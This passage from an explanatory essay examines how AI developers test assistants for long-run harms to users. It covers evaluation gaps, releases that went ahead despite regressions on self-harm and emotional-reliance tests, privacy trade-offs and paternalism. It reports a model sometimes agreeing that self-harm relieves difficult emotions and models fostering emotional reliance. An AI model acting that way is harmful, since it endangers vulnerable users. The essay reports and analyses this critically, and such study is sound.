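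Removing identities from conversation summaries hides repetition, because sixty summaries could come from sixty people or from one person over sixty evenings. To measure cumulative exposure, a company first has to link each person's conversations. It could then calculate one number per user, such as the share of messages seeking confirmation of a grievance, and show analysts only the distribution.

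### What laboratories publish, and what can stop a release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared later, most of them by outsiders. They scored how detailed each evaluation was, from 0 to 3, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it omitted. The study excluded effects on people and society because those depend on how a model is deployed, so the scores don't cover the harms that long-run tests are meant to find.

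They also interviewed ten people from developers. One said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

OpenAI and Anthropic do publish conversation tests, but bad results on users' well-being have not always stopped a release:

- GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. OpenAI released it and kept investigating.
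- In conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911, down from 0.920, according to OpenAI. The company saw no increase in undesirable answers in online experiments and released it. With error bars as wide as those for GPT-5.1, that would be weak reassurance.
- Fable 5.1 sometimes agreed that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions. Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt, which partly fixed this, and released the model.

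The third case repeats an earlier one, in which Anthropic also relied mainly on the system prompt to handle Fable 5's regressions on self-harm and said it was working on the problem in training for future models. Fable 5.1 then scored 60% without a system prompt, compared with 54% to 58% for the earlier model, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers who build on the model don't get the benefit of claude.ai's prompt unless they write a similar one, though Anthropic applies other safeguards that this test left out.

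The mental-health sections of these cards give no minimum score for release. OpenAI does require Astra to pass blocking tests before staff can use it widely, but those tests check whether the model acts within its authorized limits. System cards are also a biased record of what can stop a release, because a model that a company holds back may never get a card.

### Costs

Longer tests can require closer surveillance of private conversations. OpenAI's "safety context" combines safety signals from a user's separate conversations, and Astra's card includes tests with it switched on. The feature can protect someone whose intentions are not clear from any single message, but it also means the company's software infers a person's state of mind from things said at different times. A breach or a court order could expose these records, and people who suspect they exist, including those who most need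 a good answer, may stop confiding in the assistant.

Companies can defend analyzing users' chats by saying that they already store them. This defense is reasonable for aggregate statistics but weaker for a warning attached to one account. Tests with simulated users avoid the privacy problem entirely. A holdout survey can ask for consent, although people who agree may differ from those who don't. European rules on researchers' access to data may allow outsiders to check how companies use these methods.

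People also disagree about what to measure. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. A score for "emotional reliance" therefore depends on what the developer counts as reliance. Even a single piece of advice can be disputed. Anthropic counts it as progress that Fable 5.1 less often suggests holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm, but notes that clinicians disagree about such methods.

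The last risk is paternalism. A developer that finds more dependence on a warm assistant may make it colder for everyone, including people who were better off with it. In February 2023 the companion app Replika restricted erotic roleplay, citing safety, and some users said their companions were gone. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that negative sentiment in Reddit posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38% after a major model change. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, but a test that counts only the harms of using an assistant would miss their loss. When developers test single answers, they already count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful replies. Developers running a holdout could likewise ask users what they valued in the version they lost. Replika later gave some longstanding users limited access to earlier models, which let them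 choose for themselves.
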